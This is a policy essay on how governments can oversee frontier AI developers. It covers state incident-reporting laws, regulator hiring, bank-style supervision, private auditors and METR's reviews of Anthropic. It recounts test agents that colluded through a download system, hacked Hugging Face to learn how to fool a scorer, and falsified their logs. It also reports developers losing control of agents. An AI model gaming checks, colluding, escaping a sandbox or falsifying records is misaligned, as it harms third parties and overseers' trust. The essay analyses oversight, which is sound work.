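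Large developers must also send summaries to the office of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are normally due every three months, though Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* notes that a developer can set another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from the summaries about dangers in models that the public has never seen. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to make the assessment less rigorous or skip it.

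### Who reads the reports

The Office of Emergency Services has 1,914 posts and a budget of $3 billion for 2026–27, most of it for grants and disaster funding, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers submit their reports through a portal on the centre's web page, so cybersecurity staff are probably the first to read them.

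Such staff should understand a report about an AI agent that broke into a computer network, but they would find it harder to judge a report that a model had concealed its reasoning from its developer. In August, Governor Gavin Newsom announced a new group at the centre to defend the state against AI-assisted attacks. The group will add useful skills, but defending a network is different from testing a model.

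The office has hired at least one person who has studied the law closely. Michael Chen helped write *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, while at Oxford. It is unclear how many of his colleagues have similar knowledge. Two other people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

The office expected to finish its largest recent technical project, a new emergency telephone system, by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now expects to finish in 2030. The committee's staff complained that earlier updates to legislators had omitted or understated serious problems. Managing telephone contractors and reading AI safety reports are different tasks, but both require officials to recognise when a company's technical account is incomplete.

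The office must review every report a developer submits. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. The reporting rules give it no power to question a company, examine its logs or stop a model. California's Department of Justice enforces the law. The department asked for $4.3 million for its new duties, including about $250,000 a year for consultants, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

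In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) accept that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while government bodies verify what they claim. So far, California has relied more on trust than on verification. The report concludes that the state needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to collect information before writing strict rules, but the state will learn little from the information without people who understand it.

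### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and assigns oversight to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department does not specialize in AI, but its staff are used to supervising the same firms year after year. It has also required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017, so it has years of experience handling reports that companies are reluctant to make.

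Those habits may help. But the supervisors lent to the Dallas office in 1986 already understood savings banks, while a bank examiner who reads about a model deceiving its developer would know almost nothing about the subject. New York has probably chosen an agency with better routines for following up reports, but it still needs to hire people who can understand the reports.

In Illinois, the choice of agency may matter less than the law's requirement for outside safety auditors, who could supply some of the knowledge that officials lack. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the requirement as the first in the country. Arnold and Llerena are more worried that a warning might never reach the federal officials best able to act on it, because some state laws restrict what officials can share about a company's internal use of its models.

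All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so New York's shorter deadline would not apply to an incident that falls outside California's definition.

### Who noticed the break-in

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and shut it down by itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When it told the public on 16 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible.

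Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July staff found evidence that the company's own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI announced this the next day. It has since admitted that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. The activity leading up to the attack had begun in May.

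Governments could have read about the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI could not have told them of its role before 20 July. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities but gave no dates. European officials said they heard privately before the public did, which would have been about a day earlier at most.

The table shows when a report would have been due if the law had covered the incident and the deadline had run from 20 July. A faster reporting rule would have changed little, because the attack on Hugging Face began nine days earlier, on 11 July, according to METR.

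| Deadline | Report due | Days after the attack began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's present rule, 15 days | 4 August | 24 |
| New York's rule, 72 hours | 23 July | 12 |
| California's proposed rule, 48 hours | 22 July | 11 |
| California's rule if lives are at imminent risk, 24 hours | 21 July | 10 |

Even the 24-hour report would have been due on the day OpenAI made the incident public. The attack lasted about two and a half days, but for nine days the developer did not know what its agents had done. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot make up for that delay.

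In August OpenAI proposed a change that might shorten that gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, in case they break into other organisations' systems. This would help early detection more than a shorter deadline would, though somebody would have to check that the monitoring worked, since OpenAI's own had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

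SB 53 also lets members of the public, including victims, report incidents. Hugging Face could therefore have told the emergency office about an autonomous attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. However, the office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Publicity had one clear benefit. At a hearing in Sacramento on 10 August, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager said that the Hugging Face incident had led the company to review 141,000 of its own test logs. Through that review, the company found its own three break-ins. A confidential report to the emergency office might not have prompted the search, because the law does not list other AI companies among those who may receive such reports.

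### What METR's investigation established

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The team read some of the agents' 70,000 messages and files, and used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The researchers accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

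The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another in a system for downloading software. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

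METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to early accounts, they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong method. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

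The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they succeeded in falsifying some entries, though only on a small scale. An official who trusted the logs without checking them could therefore have been misled, even if the company had honestly handed over everything.

METR's account has important limits. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs in May. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but admits that some of its drafting choices reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The account is good evidence of what the agents did and why,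 but it says almost nothing about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

### Why the law did not seem to cover it

Jonathan Snow, who runs the emergency office's homeland security division, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. That left only the fourth category, deception by the model.

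It is harder to say whether the attack fitted that category. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an unplanned attack on a real company. Their reading seems closer to the law's wording. Even so, they doubted in July that the incident qualified, partly because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

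METR answered that question 16 days after Snow spoke. The agents had put a lot of effort into hiding it, which makes the deception part of the definition easier to meet. The remaining part, whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, is a technical judgement. A lawyer can explain what "materially" means, but not how much a discovery like this should change an estimate of the danger. One person could say no because the attack did little damage, while another could say yes because hundreds of agents secretly cooperated and falsified records.

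The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, and the office may have been right about the law. But the attack, though fairly minor as a cybersecurity incident, was alarming because of how the agents had behaved. An office whose technical staff mainly defend networks could easily give their behavior too little weight.

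The attorney general's lawyers learned more by using stronger legal powers. They served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told them it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the state's claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

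The lawyers did not need to be AI specialists to ask how often OpenAI had lost control. But they asked only after the attack had become famous, and they had not learned of it through the reporting system. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### A power to shut models down

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required companies to be able to shut down their models. After the summer's incidents he asked two state agencies, one of them the emergency office, to recommend how to strengthen the rules, including how to require a "kill switch" and how to make companies report more kinds of loss of control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

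The resulting report, dated 16 November, proposes letting the state order a model's immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed.

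According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. The report also recommends the 48-hour deadline for critical incidents and a requirement that companies show they can shut down their models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds a power to restrict the use of AI in designing its own successors. All of these measures need legislation.

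The state could use part of this package without much expertise. Anyone can watch a shutdown drill and see whether the model stops, as a steamboat inspector could see whether a boiler leaked under pressure. The drill would not show whether copies of the model were running somewhere else. Generalists could also handle an obvious emergency, such as agents disrupting hospitals while the developer admits that it cannot stop them, because the emergency office is good at reaching many organisations quickly.

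A company that sees its AI agents attacking hospitals will probably try to stop them without a state order. If it refuses, the reason will usually be that its engineers think the danger is smaller than officials do, or that a shutdown would not help. The state would then be overruling the people who know the model best. It would have to defend that decision in court against their evidence, and an incident report with only a date and a short description would not be enough to do so.

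Choosing the least restrictive measure also takes technical knowledge. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release two days before the attack began. Both were being tested without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. A well-informed official would have stopped the test and disconnected it from the internet. An official who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked another company might have switched the model off for every customer, much as Washington had done with Fable in June.

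Outside auditors could help, since the proposal would require them to give the state their unredacted findings. Someone at the state would still have to read those findings within hours and decide whether they justified an order. After each shutdown, the emergency office would also have to investigate what happened and update the state's safety guidance. Investigating the Hugging Face attack took three researchers six days inside OpenAI, with a great deal of help from AI and the company, and they covered less than three weeks of events.

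## Hiring specialists or borrowing them

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI worked for private research groups. A government that wants that kind of knowledge can hire such people, but it has to compete with some of the richest employers in the world. It can also leave them where they are and rely on their findings, though its officials then have to decide whether to believe reports they lack the expertise to write themselves.

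Surveys are little help in judging how short of specialists governments are. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* reports that most public-sector professionals name a lack of skills as an obstacle to adopting AI, but the skills a department needs to use a chatbot are different from those a regulator needs to test one.

In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but the following August it had 145. In autumn 2025 its safety unit also had no head, and the Office had not found a lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. Britain's institute, which is only a few months older, already had about 250 people, about 90 of them technical specialists.

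### Pay

| Employer | Pay for technical staff |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Office, 2025 job postings | $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, most offers | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $88,000 to $196,000) |
| Top AI companies, 2025 | Often $1 million or more, and in a few cases hundreds of millions |

The company figure comes from Transformer's description of what technical workers can earn, not from a pay survey, and it covers the whole pay package. Even so, a researcher with a million-dollar offer would earn at least five times the top of the British range, a gap that no government is likely to close.

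A government may not have to match company pay to hire specialists. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, offers early access to several companies' models, contact with the prime minister's AI adviser, and freedom from "product pressure". An OpenAI employee cannot normally study an unreleased Anthropic model. In Gailmard and Patty's model, people who care about policy accept such terms if the job gives them real influence.

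Hiring is also difficult for reasons other than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* summarises an interview in which Beth Barnes, chief executive of the private evaluator METR, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised. If there are too few qualified people in the world, a government that relies on outside evaluators still faces the shortage, because those evaluators have to recruit from the same small group.

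### How Britain hired quickly

The British institute pays each recruit a base salary plus a "technical allowance". At the lowest advertised level, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base. The allowance lets the institute offer far more cash while keeping base salaries much closer to those of other officials.

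The institute also needed to hire faster than the civil service normally does, because its candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying. British law requires departments to appoint people through fair and open competition, a principle that Northcote and Trevelyan had proposed to end patronage. But the Civil Service Commission can allow exceptions, and its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how it did so for the institute from 2024.

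The Commission tried out "Class Approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people for specified types of role if it followed an agreed process with several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results and, once satisfied, raised the limit. It has since extended Class Approvals to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

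The Commission is describing its own success here, and it does not say how many people the institute hired this way or how long each appointment took. Exceptions also risk favouritism in a field where many candidates already know their interviewers. But a hard technical interview also tests ability, and Macaulay would probably have preferred it to a minister's recommendation.

The European Commission can do much less. Its pay scales are rigid. Its staff must be EU citizens, whereas the British institute can consider almost any nationality for many technical jobs. The Commission also faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute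 in 2025, though one of the Office's best-known recruits, Friederike Grosse-Holz, had joined it from the institute.

Hiring procedure explains only part of the difference. The British institute started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, and the institute can offer researchers jobs that involve no legal enforcement. With more money, the AI Office might have hired quite well under the same rules.

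### How long recruits stay

American officials have more or less accepted that specialists will leave. At the July hearing on the testing centre's budget, Michael Kratsios said he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. Paul Christiano's time there looks like such a tour. He was the centre's head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and on the committee that governs safety across the company.

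One person's career doesn't show how long technical staff usually stay, and no AI oversight body appears to publish figures on this. Such figures would be useful. Suppose an agency has 40 technical posts, and a new recruit needs six months to learn its procedures, its powers and the companies it oversees.

| Average stay | Time to fill an empty post | Posts filled at any time | Staff past their first six months |
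| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 4 months | 34 | 26 |
| 2 years | 1 month | 38 | 29 |
| 4 years | 4 months | 37 | 32 |

On these invented figures, keeping people for four years does more good than hiring them in a month. Lewis's findings on how long American managers had been in charge suggest the same.

The argument for short tours is that technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left a company last month knows which tests its engineers distrust, while an official with four years in the job may not. An agency could employ people on two-year terms alongside long-serving staff who know the law and the companies' past behaviour. It could also let its staff do research, as the British institute does, so that their knowledge goes out of date more slowly.

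Some governments borrow people individually. Canada aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. Von Knebel warns that such schemes may make a government more dependent on industry if the knowledge leaves with the person.

### A team for each company

Peter Wills wants governments to use their specialists much as bank regulators do. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues for supervision, which means continuing oversight of a particular firm by officials with rights to information and discretion over what to examine. Supervisors can wield power with limited accountability, so he thinks a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He concludes that it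 is warranted for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Supervisors would have a right to much more than incident reports. A bank supervisor can demand almost any document, sit in on internal meetings and question staff. An AI supervisor could ask for whatever the company's own safety team relies on, including test logs and the written reasoning of its models. With discretion, the supervisor can follow up an odd result even if no rule mentions it. Wills would also let supervisors block, delay, alter or reverse a model's release.

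Most of the work would be routine. Supervisors of large banks spend much of their time reading regular reports and checking how well the banks manage their own risks. They examine the underlying data only when something looks wrong or is very important. Supervisors of an AI company might start by reviewing how it runs its evaluations, then repeat one whose result surprised them.

Teams also stay with one firm long enough to know it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Teams of that size for six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people. The British institute already has about that many technical staff, although they do other work. The EU's safety unit has about 40 people. Paying 120 people the institute's top advertised salary would cost £17.4 million a year, which is about a quarter of the institute's budget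 but more than the American centre receives in total.

This approach suits the period before release, when users and journalists cannot see a model. In May, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack, two months before anyone noticed the attack. A supervisor with access to the logs would have had a chance to spot that activity. OpenAI's own staff had the same chance and missed it, so access would not have been enough. But a supervisor would not have had to divide their time between safety and releasing the next model.

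Wills's last condition, that supervision could achieve the goal, is the most doubtful for AI. Banks and their supervisors share established measures of risk, yet Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed to act in time. AI supervisors would have to judge safety with much weaker measures. But a rule that names particular tests would go out of date even faster than a supervisor's knowledge would.

Supervision also makes capture more likely. Supervisors see the same people every week and promise to keep what they learn confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the supervisors have become too lenient. Wills lists remedies from banking and nuclear power, some of which fit AI better than others.

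| Remedy | How well it fits frontier AI |
| --- | --- |
| Move supervisors to another company at least every five years | Easy, though many may leave before then |
| Bar them from jobs at supervised companies for several years | Removes a temptation but makes recruitment harder |
| Examine one subject at every company at once | Very well, since there are few companies and a missing test would stand out |
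| Divide supervision among overlapping agencies | Poorly, if they all have to agree before anyone acts |
| Have outsiders review the supervisors' work, or appoint a devil's advocate | Well, if the reviewers can see the same evidence |

A company can still hide things from a resident team. Supervisors cannot read everything, so they rely on the company's staff to select and summarise material, and managers can always talk in person without leaving a record. Every kind of regulation has this weakness, but officials who can ask for the original files are better placed than those who receive a short form 15 days after an incident.

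### Private verification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that governments leave this work to several competing private bodies, which the government would authorise to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

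He gives several reasons why a government regulator would do worse. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he doubts that anyone can govern AI without using it. Congress tends to underfund technical offices even when both parties support them, and he cites the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips as an example. Companies may also refuse to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

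Ball does not list hiring among the problems peculiar to government. He concedes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited able experts despite government pay scales and slow procedures. His point about funding has held up well in the United States, where the testing centre received the same $10 million three years running, but it fits Britain poorly. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that no agency can gather the detailed knowledge that rules for a new technology require. If so, an agency would also find it hard to set standards for private certifiers.

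His argument about trust looks weaker now that companies have begun negotiating with private evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, and would presumably fear the same from any well-informed outsider.

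Competition between certifiers is the riskier part of the plan, because a developer benefits from buying a lenient certificate and the people its model harms have no say in the purchase. Car makers, by contrast, have a reason to build good cars because buyers suffer from bad ones. Ball expects this problem and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but enforcing any such safeguard requires someone in government who can tell a lenient certifier from a strict one.

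California has begun to build a version of this system. According to Random Lengths News, two recently signed laws lay the groundwork. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Gillian Hadfield, whose work with Jack Clark on "regulatory markets" Ball names as his main influence, advised on the state's November proposals. Unlike Ball's version, the proposals would have the state write the baseline standards itself and would require companies to undergo verification at every stage from training to deployment.

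Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. At the federal level, companies have so far only pledged, under a White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions.

### Who pays and checks the auditors

Official approval of private assessors has gone wrong before. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave a few credit-rating agencies a special status that kept competitors out, and von Knebel counts the resulting oligopoly among the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. A registry of AI auditors with strict entry rules could also create an oligopoly, particularly as so few organisations can do the work at present, while lax rules would admit auditors who can't do it.

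The source of the auditor's income matters as much. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and believes that a harsh report has an even chance of costing it the next four years' work. A harsh report then costs it $10 million on average. If the state fines auditors $20 million for missing a serious fault but rechecks only one audit in ten, overlooking a fault costs an average of $2 million, even if every recheck is perfect, so the auditor expects to lose less money by being lenient.

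The state could recheck more than half of the audits, or raise the fine above $100 million, which might bankrupt the auditor. It could more cheaply choose the auditor itself and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that no developer could switch to another auditor. Bank regulators commonly collect fees from the firms they oversee. In 1852, Congress likewise stopped steamboat owners from paying their inspectors directly.

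Rechecking need not take many people. METR's longest published study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Three rechecks a year on that scale would take roughly two full-time specialists. They would have to be very good, and no two people know enough about biology, hacking and machine learning to recheck every kind of audit. Still, a state could probably afford six specialists even if it could not afford a hundred.

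### METR and Anthropic

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's own risk assessments since the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviews have had some effect. METR (2026) found in May that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim, made in its August report, that as of July there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate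 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

An official who read only the verdict would have learned that Anthropic and its reviewer, METR, agreed, but would have missed the early warning in their disagreement over the reason. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve, and the company's tests can't be relied on to detect the increase. METR also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

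Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but could not search the logs for omitted evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions, but when a company can veto a review, readers cannot know whether it has suppressed others.

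For its next, much deeper study, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

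This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company was less certain and allowed that it might have passed that point (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

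Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis. The public learned in November of METR's doubt about models from July. If Anthropic now progresses twice as fast as before, the months in between were equivalent to most of a year at the old pace.

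Readers could not check how METR reached its estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but thought that publishing "a roadmap" would increase the danger (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The reasoning is sensible, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares and had secrets to protect.

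METR limited the damage by listing the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With a few noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to that report's conclusions. The report concerned the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, whereas the autumn study concerned how a company improves its models, which competitors would be keen to learn. Outside evaluators may therefore find it hardest to publish evidence on the subjects where progress is fastest.

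The terms have since improved. In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data and the design of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both of METR's autumn studies began under earlier agreements, so neither tested the new terms.

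Dario Amodei has compared evaluators of this kind to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

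The charge that METR is close to Anthropic is fair, but METR has contradicted Anthropic on important points, so its ties have evidently not kept it quiet. The other two charges are harder to answer. Six people is less than half the team the Federal Reserve assigned to a large bank, and METR had only about 30 staff, so it could not do the same work at every developer. Anthropic also chose METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

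Even if a government did not match METR's expertise, it could provide authority that the company cannot revoke. Anthropic said it made the redactions because other developers could use the evidence, but that reason does not apply to an official bound to keep it secret. California's proposal to make auditors give the state their unredacted findings would therefore avoid much of the problem. The official would still need to know enough to ask researchers at METR and Anthropic why they were unsure how to interpret the data.
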